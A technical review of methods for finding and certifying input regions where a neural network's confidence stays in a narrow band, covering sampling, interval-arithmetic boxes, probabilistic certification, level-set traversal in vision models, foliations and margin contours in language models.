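Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, choose a target output and look for inputs from a data distribution that produce it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an input given the target is proportional to the input's probability under the data distribution times the probability that the classifier gives it the target output. Sampling directly from this posterior fails because the level set, meaning the inputs with exactly the target output, has zero volume, so a random input practically never lands on it.

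They therefore accept inputs whose predicted probabilities are close to the target. For each input, they centre a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, on the classifier's output. The input's score is the density of that distribution at the target. A parameter α sets the tolerance. With two classes and α = 10, as in their first experiment, the spread around 0.5 is about 0.15. A spread of 0.02 around 0.92 would need an α of about 180.

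The data distribution comes from a generative model, which turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The sampler, a standard method called Metropolis–Hastings, works on the code:

1. Draw a random code and generate its image.
2. Add a little random noise to the code and generate a second image.
3. Score each code by how common it is, times how well the classifier's output fits the target.
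4. Move to the new code if its score is higher. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the starting point no longer matters, and keep the last code.

This sampling needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients, so it also works for decision trees or for a model behind an online service. Many chains run in parallel from different random codes, so they can end in separate pieces of the preimage, such as the two rings in the earlier example with two confidence peaks.

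For MNIST, Booth and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), which tends to produce blurry images, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces sharper ones, both with five-number codes. One target was a probability of 0.46 each for "1" and "7" and 0.01 for every other digit. Most of the VAE's samples for this target looked like something between the two digits, with a short horizontal stroke.

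Across all targets, the average deviation was between 1.83% and 7.92%. The formula averages over ten classes, so the total deviation is ten times larger. For "1" against "7" with the VAE, an average of 6.22% adds up to 62 percentage points, which means that about 31 points of probability were on the wrong classes. A plain "1" with a confidence of 100% would score 10.8%. These samples are much too imprecise for a band of ±0.02. With the GAN, the final selection contained fewer than ten distinct codes, which Booth and colleagues attribute to the classifier's overconfidence.

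Later that year, the same four researchers improved the method in *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) by replacing the Dirichlet distribution with a normal one of standard deviation 0.05. For MNIST they also switched to a sampler that follows gradients, which gives up one of the original method's advantages. With a target of 0.5 each for "1" and "7", the average confidences were both 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. With a target of 0.6 for "8" and 0.4 for "9", the averages were 0.58 and 0.37, both with standard deviations of 0.04. If the confidences in "8" follow a normal distribution, about a third of them lie within 0.02 of the target, and a user can discard the rest.

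Sampling is most useful for confidences that are rare in the data. Among the 10,000 MNIST test images, only 12 had a confidence between 40% and 60% in each of two classes, and they covered 10 of the 45 pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 38 pairs using the VAE, but rarely succeeded with the GAN. To find out why, Booth and colleagues trained a second classifier to be undecided between each digit and the next. With the same GAN, sampling then succeeded for all ten of these pairs. The sampler therefore worked, and the earlier failures occurred because the ordinary classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions for sharp images like the GAN's.

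They also applied the method to CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. In one sampled scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder reduced this confidence to 0.1%.

Each sampling step took 1.18 seconds for MNIST on a 2016 graphics card, so a run of 2,000 steps takes about 40 minutes. Booth and colleagues say the method is limited to short latent codes and leave to later work the question of how much of the level set the samples cover.

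A user who needs the band region still has to test whether each sample connects to the starting input. If the generator is continuous, a path between two latent codes gives a path between two images, and the user can check the confidence along it. But images made from five numbers form a surface with at most five dimensions, while a level set of MNIST images has 783. The samples therefore show how realistic digits can vary at that confidence, and very little about the other directions.

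Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimate what share of all possible inputs receives each output value, ignoring the data distribution. Applied to a band, their method would measure the size of its preimage. But most possible images are noise. In one of their two-class tests, both networks gave very negative logits to most of the images that people could not recognise.

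### Proving that a whole box stays in the band

Interval arithmetic can prove a statement about every input in a box without evaluating each one separately. It replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that must contain it. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, give the rules. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends. For an increasing function such as ReLU or the sigmoid, it is enough to apply the function to both ends.

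With two classes, the band from 0.90 to 0.94 is a pair of linear constraints on the logit z, namely z ≥ 2.197 and z ≤ 2.752. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ + h₂ + 0.44.

At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, so z = 2.44 and the confidence is 0.92. In the box where x₁ ranges from 0.95 to 1.05 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.55, h₁ lies in [1.4, 1.6], h₂ in [0.4, 0.6], and z in [2.24, 2.64]. Every input in the box therefore has a confidence between 0.904 and 0.933, which is inside the band. Since the box is connected and contains the starting input, all of it belongs to the band region, which no test of individual points can prove.

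A box twice as wide, with x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, is also in the band. Both units are on throughout it, so z = 2x₁ + 0.44, which ranges only from 2.24 to 2.64. Interval arithmetic, however, gives [1.3, 1.7] for h₁, [0.3, 0.7] for h₂ and [2.04, 2.84] for z, which extends beyond the band on both sides. The bounds on z are too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although x₂ raises one exactly as much as it lowers the other.

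Cutting the box into smaller pieces reduces this error. Five strips, each 0.04 wide in x₂, are enough here, because the calculation gives [2.20, 2.68] for every strip. Carrying linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges also helps, because the two contributions of x₂ then cancel.

With several classes, softmax makes the constraints nonlinear. The confidence in class k is at least 0.90 exactly when the sum of exp(zⱼ − zₖ) over the other classes is at most 1/9, and at most 0.94 when that sum is at least 0.064. Simple linear conditions can guarantee either limit, but not both. With ten classes, the confidence is guaranteed to be at least 0.90 if every other score is at least 4.39 below zₖ, and at most 0.94 if one of them is at most 2.75 below, but no input can meet both conditions. A program therefore has to bound the sum itself, which interval arithmetic can do because the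 exponential function is increasing.

### Inner and outer approximations

In 1993, Jaulin and Walter published SIVIA, an algorithm that computes an inner approximation, which contains only inputs in the band but may miss some, and an outer approximation, which contains all of them but may include others. It starts with a box that covers all permitted inputs and uses interval arithmetic to bound the output over that box. If the whole range lies in the band, the box joins the inner approximation. If the range and the band don't overlap, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, down to a minimum size. The undecided boxes lie mostly along the edge of the region, and together with the inner boxes they form the outer approximation.

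In the example, the box with x₁ from 1.3 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5 has a logit of at least 2.94, so SIVIA would discard it. If discarded boxes completely surround one piece of the preimage, they also prove that it is separate from any piece outside them. Neither tracing nor sampling can prove this.

Adam and Likas apply SIVIA to a confidence band, the interval from o − β to o + β around a classifier's output o. The number of boxes grows so quickly with the number of input features that they call the computation "intolerable" at about ten features. They therefore vary one feature at a time, keep the others fixed, and define a feature's relevance as the share of its range that takes the output outside the interval.

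They tested this on a small network that classifies irises by four measurements. For one flower, petal length had a relevance of 0.70, meaning that only 30% of its range kept the output between 0.8 and 1. Sepal width had a relevance of zero, but it could still affect the output once another measurement changes.

For MNIST, they examined each of the 784 pixels separately in a network with 100 hidden units. The interval ran from the image's own confidence to 1, so any decrease in confidence, however small, counted as leaving it. A pixel that lowers the confidence by a millionth can therefore get the same relevance as one that changes the predicted digit.

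Boxes fit a slanted region badly, even when the bounds are exact. The largest box inside the slab for w = (3, 4) has sides of 0.092 and 0.069, half the range each feature has when the other is held fixed. For a linear model with n features that all matter, the largest box gives each feature 1/n of the range it has when the others are held fixed. If each of 784 pixels could vary by 78 grey levels with the others fixed, the box would let each pixel vary by only about a tenth of a level.

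### Boxes tested on random points

A weaker guarantee takes much less computation. If n random inputs from a box are all in the band, most of the box is probably in the band too. If less than a share R of the box's volume is in the band, the probability that all n inputs are in the band is below Rⁿ. Drawing n = ln δ / ln R inputs, rounded up, therefore keeps the probability of accepting such a box below δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379, regardless of the number of features or the size of the network.

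*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a method called RF-ProVe. The method labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network gives the desired output, then trains shallow decision trees on the labels. Each end point, or leaf, of a tree corresponds to a box. RF-ProVe selects the leaves that contain only inputs with the desired output. It keeps a leaf's box if the leaf already holds n inputs or if the box passes a test on n new ones.

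They compared it with PREMAP, which proves that every input in its boxes qualifies. The tasks were aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS), balancing a pole (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and an aerospace control task (Dubinsrejoin). Coverage is the estimated share of the true preimage that lies inside the boxes, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that does not qualify.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
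|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

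An exact method took 6,352 seconds and used 131 boxes for VCAS. Without the test on new inputs, RF-ProVe's error rose to about 3.5% on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin.

The measured results are stronger evidence than the theory. The limit of 0.001 applies to each test separately, so if the trees propose 1,000 bad boxes, one may pass on average. A leaf that already holds 1,379 training inputs gets no new test, even though its borders were chosen to exclude the failures seen in training. The coverage theorem requires at least n training inputs in every smallest cell. For trees of depth 5, as in the experiments, that takes 1.4 million inputs even with two features, but Marzari and colleagues used 20,000. The theorem also assumes that the true preimage is a union of boxes.

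All four tasks concern the network's decision, not its confidence. RF-ProVe could handle a confidence band by labelling inputs as inside or outside it, but a narrow band would give it few positive examples. If the band covers 0.1% of the input range, 20,000 random inputs contain about 20 positive examples.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the largest cube around an input in which an explanation stays accurate. The explanation is a simple formula that imitates the classifier near the input. Its fidelity is 1 minus the difference between the formula's output and the classifier's. If the formula is the constant 0.92, a fidelity of at least 0.98 means the classifier's confidence is between 0.90 and 0.94, so the same algorithm can find a cube of inputs whose confidence stays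 in that band.

It tests random points in a cube, enlarges the cube if none fails, and shrinks it if one does. The most elaborate version tests mostly around the worst points found so far. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to ResNet50, a large image classifier, on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They set the fidelity to 0.75, which allows a difference of 0.25, far looser than ±0.02.

The guarantee depends on the share of the cube where the fidelity is close to its minimum. If this share is 0.1%, 1,000 tests find such a point with a probability of about 63%, and 10,000 tests almost certainly do. The share is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same tests, which cannot reveal a failure if none of them lands near it. In a synthetic problem with ten inputs, the largest correct half-width was 0.1, but one version of the method returned 0.117 on average with 10,000 tests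 per region.

With many inputs, a cube can be much wider if almost every point, rather than every point, must lie in the band. For example, if a logit is the sum of 100 inputs plus a constant and the starting confidence is 0.92, a cube around the starting input lies wholly in the band up to a half-width of 0.00245. At a half-width of 0.016, about 99.5% of the volume is still in the band, because random changes mostly cancel each other. But the confidence falls to 0.70 at the worst corner, which random tests almost never reach but someone could reach by lowering all the inputs together.

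*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) allows each feature its own range, so the box need not be a cube, and requires the simple formula to match on 99% of the box's volume. They prove that finding even roughly the largest such box can take on the order of "D choose D/2" evaluations, where D is the number of features. That is 252 evaluations for ten features and 155 million for thirty.

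Their practical algorithm finds a range for each feature separately and then combines the features step by step. On a cancer data set with 30 features, its boxes had about 10¹⁵ times the volume of those from a method that pushes the sides outwards, which corresponds to sides about three times as long. In these experiments, Havasi and colleagues counted a point as a match whenever the formula and the model predicted the same class, so the volumes don't show how large a box with nearly constant confidence would be.

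### Guaranteeing a confidence by fixing features

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. It describes a box in which the features in the set are fixed and the rest are free. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) asked how low the confidence can fall inside such a box.

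They studied boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many decision trees to get a logit. Their algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each one in turn. Each time, a logic solver finds the lowest confidence the free features could produce, and the feature stays free only if this minimum is above a chosen floor. The table gives averages for 100 inputs from the positive class of each data set. The last two columns use a floor of 75% of the input's logit.

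| Data set (features) | Input's own confidence | Ordinary guarantee | Features fixed | Guarantee with floor | Features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

On Spambase, the classifier was 92% confident on average, but the ordinary explanations guaranteed only 52% confidence. These sufficient reasons guarantee little more than the label, though a reader who sees them next to a confidence of 92% could easily assume they account for it. Fixing about six more features raised the guarantee to 89%.

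For up to 34% of the inputs, depending on the data set and class, Chagas and colleagues found a different explanation of the same size with a stronger guarantee.

The method sets a minimum confidence but no maximum, though it could enforce both if the solver also computed the highest possible confidence. For an input at 0.92, a floor of 0.90 would be stricter than any floor tested, since it is 90% of the input's own logit. It would probably require fixing some features that the 75% floor leaves free. The method also holds each fixed feature at a single value, so the explanation doesn't show how far those features could move.

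Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, learn an input region and an output range together. Inputs inside the region should produce outputs within the range, and all other inputs should produce outputs outside the range. The score is the share of inputs inside the region that meet this condition, multiplied by the share of inputs outside the region that meet it. This rewards regions that capture all of a behaviour, which a single box around one input is not designed to do.

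The score would be less informative for a narrow band that a user fixed in advance. Suppose that 1% of inputs have a confidence in the band, and that the region contains a tenth of these and no other inputs. Every input inside the region succeeds, as do 99.1% of those outside, so the score is 0.991 even though the region misses nine tenths of the inputs in the band.

### Choosing between the methods

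Certified boxes are useful for setting a safety margin on a few features, because only a proof can rule out rare failures. Sampling is useful for finding realistic inputs with the same confidence, including ones unlike the starting input. Tracing is useful for following curved trade-offs between many features, which boxes represent poorly. A user can also combine the three methods, for example by certifying a small box around the starting input, tracing outwards from it, and sampling to find pieces of the region that the trace cannot reach.

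| | Tracing | Sampling | Proved boxes | Tested boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None between the points | None on how much the samples cover | Every input in an inner box is in the band | A large share of the volume, with high probability |
| Shape | Points along curved level sets | Scattered realistic inputs | One box or a union of boxes | One box or a union of boxes |
| Reach | The piece that contains the starting input | Any piece that the generative model can produce | All permitted inputs if there are few features | One box around the input, or all permitted inputs if there are few features |
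| Cost | One backward pass per output at each step | Thousands of steps per run, about a second each for MNIST | Can grow exponentially with the number of features | About 1,400 evaluations to test one box at 99.5% |
| Largest network tried | BERT and vision transformers | Image classifiers for CLEVR scenes, and a ResNet | Small control networks, or 784 pixels one at a time | ResNet50 |

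## What equal-confidence regions show about decision geometry

Researchers have used tracing and related searches to study the extent and shape of regions in trained networks. Most of this work only kept the predicted label the same or the confidence above a minimum. None of the main studies kept one class's confidence within a band that had both a lower and an upper limit, so their results are only indirect evidence about the band region.

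### From a goose to a terrier

The most direct evidence comes from Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier. It repeats these steps up to 400 times:

1. Take the difference between the target and the current image.
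2. Remove the part of that difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for the source class.
3. Move 1% of the way along what remains.
4. Add a small correction that raises the confidence in the source class, limited to 0.002 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the confidence is now more than 0.2 below that of the source image.

The loss is −ln p, so its gradient is parallel to the gradient of the confidence p, and the second step leaves a null direction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs and therefore 150,527 independent null directions. The algorithm chooses among them by aiming at a target.

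The fourth step resembles the Newton correction, except that it can raise the confidence but never lower it back to its starting value. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the sets they explore "equi-confidence" level sets, but the algorithm enforces only a minimum confidence.

The experiments used two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer DeiT-S, on ImageNet photographs, with about 1,000 source images and five targets for each. They also included an adversarially trained version of each network, which was trained on images altered by up to 4 grey levels per pixel to cause errors. The second column of the table gives the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target, in grey levels out of 255. Each triangle has the source image and two final images as its corners.

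| Network | Distance from target | Source confidence | Average on straight paths | Average in triangles | Share of triangle at most 0.1 below source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% |
| DeiT-S | 3 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 12 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% |

With the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. With the adversarially trained DeiT-S, the final image still shows visible traces of the source image.

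Keeping the confidence nearly constant barely slows the algorithm's progress toward the target, because it removes only one of the 150,528 directions in which the algorithm can move. If the algorithm moved straight at the target, covering 1% of the remaining distance with each step, every 100 steps would reduce the distance to 37% of its previous value, and 1.8% of the original distance would remain after 400 steps. In a separate test on 500 images, the distances after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps were 0.141, 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008, which is close to that rate.

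The correction matters much more. Without it, the walks ended an average of 24 grey levels from their targets, which indicates that many lost more than 0.2 of confidence and stopped early. A correction a tenth of the usual size brought the distance back to 2 grey levels.

The final image is an adversarial example, a terrier photograph with a faint pattern that makes the network classify it as a goose. Such images were already well known. The new finding is that the network's confidence in "goose" stays high along a path from this image to the goose image, and also along the straight line between them. To check that this isn't true of every adversarial example, Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and used a standard attack to alter one image in each pair so that the network gave it the other's label. The median confidence in that label was high at both ends of the straight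 line between the two images but fell almost to zero in between.

The confidences in the table also show how far the method departs from a band. For DeiT-S, the average rises from 0.85 at the source to 0.94 along the straight paths, so a large part of each path would lie above a band of ±0.02 around the source's confidence. In the triangles, 54% of the points have at least the source's confidence, and only 13% fall below it by 0.1 or less. A two-sided version would need the Newton correction in place of the fourth step. It might get just as far, since small changes can lower a network's confidence as well as raise it, but these experiments don't test that.

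### Connected, star-like or convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is a stricter condition than connectedness. Being star-like is stricter than being connected but looser than being convex, because it requires only one centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. A five-pointed star is star-like but not convex, since the line between two adjacent tips runs outside it.

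Balasubramanian and colleagues report a star-like substructure, with the source image at the centre and a limb towards each target. Any collection of straight lines from one point is star-like, so the finding is that the confident region contains a star with many long limbs. The whole region would be star-like around the source only if the straight line from the source to every confident input stayed within the region. Their comparison with standard attacks is evidence against this, because the classifier assigned high confidence in the same class to the adversarial examples and the unaltered images they were paired with, but not to the inputs on the straight lines between them.

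A convex region would fill the triangles completely, so they test convexity. For the ordinary ResNet-50, 51% of points are within 0.1 of the source's confidence. The two straight paths from the source inflate this figure, because they contain 21 of the 66 evenly spaced points, which form a grid with 11 on each side. If all 21 are within 0.1, only about 28% of the other 45 are. Widening the tolerance to 0.3 raises the overall share to just 54%, so the confidence drops steeply at the edge of the region.

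Adversarial training widened the region for ResNet-50 and narrowed it for DeiT-S. The ResNet-50 difference could arise partly because the adversarially trained network's walks stopped further from their targets, which makes the triangles easier to fill. But an ordinary ResNet-50 whose walks were stopped after 200 steps, 13 grey levels from the target, filled only 65%, compared with 79% for the adversarially trained one at 7 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks filled more than 99% of their triangles and an ordinary one filled 81%, but their walks ended around 30 grey levels from the target and the ordinary network's ended at 5.

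A single bad point in a sample can refute convexity, but no sample can prove it. Testing mixtures of many inputs, as well as pairs from all over the region, including pairs of blind spots, would give stronger support. Convexity can be proved within one activation region of a ReLU network. There, requiring a minimum confidence in class k is equivalent to setting an upper limit on the sum of exp(zⱼ − zₖ) over the other classes. Each term is a convex function of the input, so the inputs that meet the requirement form a convex set. Any failure of convexity must therefore come from how the activation regions join.

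A region that is star-like when defined only by a minimum confidence may not be star-like once an upper limit is added. Around a peak, for example, the inputs with confidence between 0.90 and 0.94 form a shell, and a straight line from one side of the shell to the other passes through inputs with confidence above 0.94.

The evidence for connectedness is older and concerns only the label. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) studied CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Its algorithm takes two inputs with the same label and tests the midpoint between them. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm moves it to the nearest input with the shared label. It then repeats this on each half of the path until every sampled point has that label.

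The experiment used 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. In the first, both inputs were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was a photograph of something else, altered to receive the same label as the other input. In the third, one was altered random noise. The algorithm found a path for every pair. This is not very surprising, because a small alteration can give almost any image a chosen label, so the algorithm nearly always has a suitable point close by.

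Fawzi and colleagues also found that the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not.

Their measurements of curvature help explain why straight paths do so well. On CIFAR-10, the decision boundary near natural images was almost flat in most directions, and the few curved directions were largely the same from image to image. They collected 200 of these shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured how much of various changes to an image lay within them. For one network, these directions contained 0.64 of the length of an adversarial perturbation, 0.25 of the length of random noise, and only 0.10 of the length of the difference between two images (41%, 6% and 1% of squared length). A straight path between two images therefore mostly avoids the directions in which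 the boundary curves.

In Swaminathan and Akgün's 2026 experiments, every tested loop of same-label images could be filled, which fits this account. A star-like set has no holes, because any loop in it can shrink along straight lines to the centre. The test can also detect holes, since loops around a known hole in an artificial region stayed unfilled once the hole was at least as large as the test's resolution. Filling loops took more work in untrained networks than in trained ones, which suggests that training makes the label regions simpler.

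### Single units have separate peaks

A unit inside a network also has level sets, each containing the images that give it the same activation. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, compared such sets in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with those of neurons in monkey visual cortex. They held one unit's activation, rather than the confidence in a class, near a chosen value.

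For the network, they took 60 units from each of six layers and found a "peak image" that strongly activated each unit. They then searched for images that produced a given activation but looked as different as possible from the peak image. Some searches started at the peak image and others at random images. They ran 792,000 searches in total, using 11 activation levels and five kinds of search for each unit, with 40 repetitions of each combination.

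If a level set were a single piece, both kinds of search should get equally far from the peak. The searches with random starts got farther in every layer, about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far in two middle layers and by larger factors in higher ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets generally consist of separate pieces, with middle-layer peaks joined by ridges and higher-layer peaks more isolated.

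This assumes that a search starting at the peak can reach every part of its piece. If the search gets stuck, one connected set will look like several. The searches also used only images from a generative model with 4,096 inputs, so two pieces might connect through images that the generator can't make. The paths found by Fawzi and colleagues and by Level Set Traversal depend on faint patterns that a generator of natural-looking images may well exclude. Separate peaks for units are therefore compatible with connected regions for classes.

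Close to a single peak, the shapes also differ by layer. In the second-to-last layer, the furthest image at a given activation level was on average 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest one, so the activation fell at a similar rate in every direction. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, because moving in some directions hardly changed the unit's activation.

Wang and Ponce traced level curves on 90 two-dimensional maps of neural responses in the monkeys. One neuron responded most strongly to a red-pink round object, and the curve at 80% of its maximum response ran through images of that object in every hue. The neuron was thus insensitive to colour, but most curves corresponded to changes that are hard to describe briefly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a related result for the output units of a vision transformer. Images that left a unit's response unchanged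 were much harder to interpret when the search varied the pixels than when it varied the network's middle or higher-level representations.

### Leaves that run across the level sets

Every input has exactly one output, so the level sets of a network fill the input space without overlapping. Mathematicians call such a division into smooth sheets a foliation, and each sheet a leaf. A second foliation can cross the first, as the lines of steepest ascent cross the contour lines on a map.

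Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, study the second kind. For a classifier with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, they form the matrix

G = Σₖ pₖ (∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

It has the same null directions as the pullback metric of all m probabilities. The leaves follow the remaining directions, of which there are at most m − 1, so at most nine for ten digits. Moving along a leaf changes the prediction, while moving at right angles to it does not.

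With several classes, leaves of this kind do not always exist. A short step along the first gradient followed by one along the second ends at a slightly different point than the same steps in the opposite order. The leaves exist only if this difference always lies in the span of the gradients.

Grementieri and Fioresi prove that the non-null directions fit together into surfaces, called leaves, in ReLU networks if the number of these directions is constant. The gradients of the scores don't change within one activation region, so each leaf is flat there. In *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, Tron and Fioresi (2024) show that the directions don't fit together this way in networks with GeLU or sigmoid activations. Adding the Lie brackets of the nine gradient directions gave about 45 dimensions at the tested points. Nine directions form 36 pairs, so nearly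 every pair added a new dimension. The level sets don't depend on this condition and still exist in smooth networks.

The bolder claim is that all valid MNIST images lie on one leaf, the "data leaf". Grementieri and Fioresi tested it on a partly trained convolutional network, because full training makes the gradients almost vanish. They moved from one test image towards another, keeping only the part of each step that lay along the current leaf, and reached images that looked like the destination. When they started from a noisy image, the noise remained even after 10,000 steps, so they could not reach a clean one.

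The experiment separates digits from noise, but it is weak evidence that the images lie on a single leaf. If they did, a nine-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional space would have to pass through tens of thousands of images. The walks used steps of length 0.1 and sometimes took as many as 5,000, for a total length of 500. If pixels run from 0 to 1, opposite corners of the whole image space are only 28 apart. The algorithm does not return a point to its leaf after a step, so a walk this long can move from one leaf to another.

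Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, prove that for typical weights the permitted directions change abruptly where ReLU units switch on or off. They fix this by permitting no directions on a set of hyperplanes that contains these points, and prove that the result is a foliation whose leaves can differ in dimension. But a nine-dimensional leaf ends where it meets one of these hyperplanes, so the theorem doesn't provide a single leaf that joins digits on different sides of them.

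Tron and Fioresi found that, in a network trained on MNIST, the eigenvalues of G were much smaller at MNIST images than at random noise. A network with random weights did not show this pattern. They take this as a sign that the data lie close to places where the number of non-null directions drops. A simpler explanation is that the network is very confident on its training data, since the eigenvalues of G, like those of the pullback metric, shrink as the confidence nears 1. Computing the eigenvalues from the raw scores would distinguish between the two explanations.

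Grementieri and Fioresi call the null directions "noise directions" because moving along them, at right angles to the leaves, turned digits into noise while the classifier's confidence stayed high. But they chose these directions at random, and a large random change to an image nearly always looks like noise. When Balasubramanian and colleagues instead moved along null directions toward a photograph, they reached an image that looked like a terrier. The name therefore reflects the random choice of direction more than the level set itself.

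### Contours of equal margin in language models

A language model that writes whole answers has far too many possible outputs for a list of class probabilities. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, estimate that one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens has about 10¹⁶⁹⁷⁹⁰ decision regions. They therefore reduce each prompt x to one number, which depends only on its two most probable answers:

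Φ(x) = (ln P(y₁|x) − ln P(y₂|x))².

If the two most likely answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, then Φ = (ln(0.6/0.3))² = (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48. A contour joins prompts with the same Φ. The contour at zero is the decision boundary, where the two most likely answers tie.

With only two possible answers, the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities is the absolute value of the logit. Φ is the square of this difference, so confidence between 0.90 and 0.94 corresponds to Φ between 4.83 and 7.57. With more answers, inputs on the same contour have the same margin but can differ in confidence. For example, two answers with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 give the same Φ of 0.48 as two with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30, although the model is far less sure of either. Prompts are discrete, so a smooth surface in a plot comes from interpolation and can't show that a path of real prompts joins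 two points.

Liang and colleagues estimate Φ by sampling K answers and comparing the two most probable ones in the sample. The estimate is exact if the sample includes the two most probable answers overall. If each has a probability of 1%, about 370 samples give a 95% chance of including both. Long answers usually have much smaller probabilities, which makes the estimates rough. Estimates from 10,000 samples differed from a 20,000-sample reference by less than 64 in 90% of cases. That error may be acceptable when Φ is in the hundreds, but a band only 2.7 wide would be undetectable. For a single next token, one run of the model gives every probability, so no sampling is needed.

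Liang and colleagues used the surface to compare models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. On harmful prompts, the aligned models had a flatter and lower surface. They interpret this as the removal of confident harmful answers, leaving broad areas that favour refusal. However, a low Φ means only that the top two answers are close in probability. Those answers could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer. Liang and colleagues discuss filtering out similar answers, and sorting the answers into refusals and non-refusals would make the flat areas easier to interpret.

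A second example uses a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books by giving their text a lower probability. The surface became jagged even for unrelated prompts, but much less so when the model also trained on text it was supposed to remember. The contours show that the damage spread beyond its intended target, and seeing this doesn't require precise values of Φ.

### Harmless invariance or blindness

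A large flat region can be a strength, because a classifier should give the same answer when the lighting or background changes. The region can also be a defect, if the answer stays the same when the feature that should determine it changes. The region's size and shape don't show which is the case, because the output is constant in both.

A person would change the label from goose to terrier, but the network keeps it because of a faint pattern that people can't see. Without that pattern, the network would normally recognise the terrier, so it does respond to the dog, only less strongly than to the pattern. The result therefore shows excessive sensitivity in a few directions as much as insensitivity in the rest. It doesn't show how often the network fails to recognise a terrier in ordinary photographs.

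*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a more ordinary change, blur. It tests three models that answer questions about pictures, using increasingly blurred images from twelve benchmarks. The test requires only that the answer stay the same. It follows each answer through the whole sequence because some answers change and later return to the original, which a comparison of the first and last images would miss.

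On one benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% on sharp images to 56.8% at the strongest blur, while the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. An unchanged answer is as correct under blur as it was on the sharp image, so the 93.3% shows only that these answers were about as accurate as the average answer on sharp images. We can't tell from it whether the models could still make out the object or had guessed it from the question all along.

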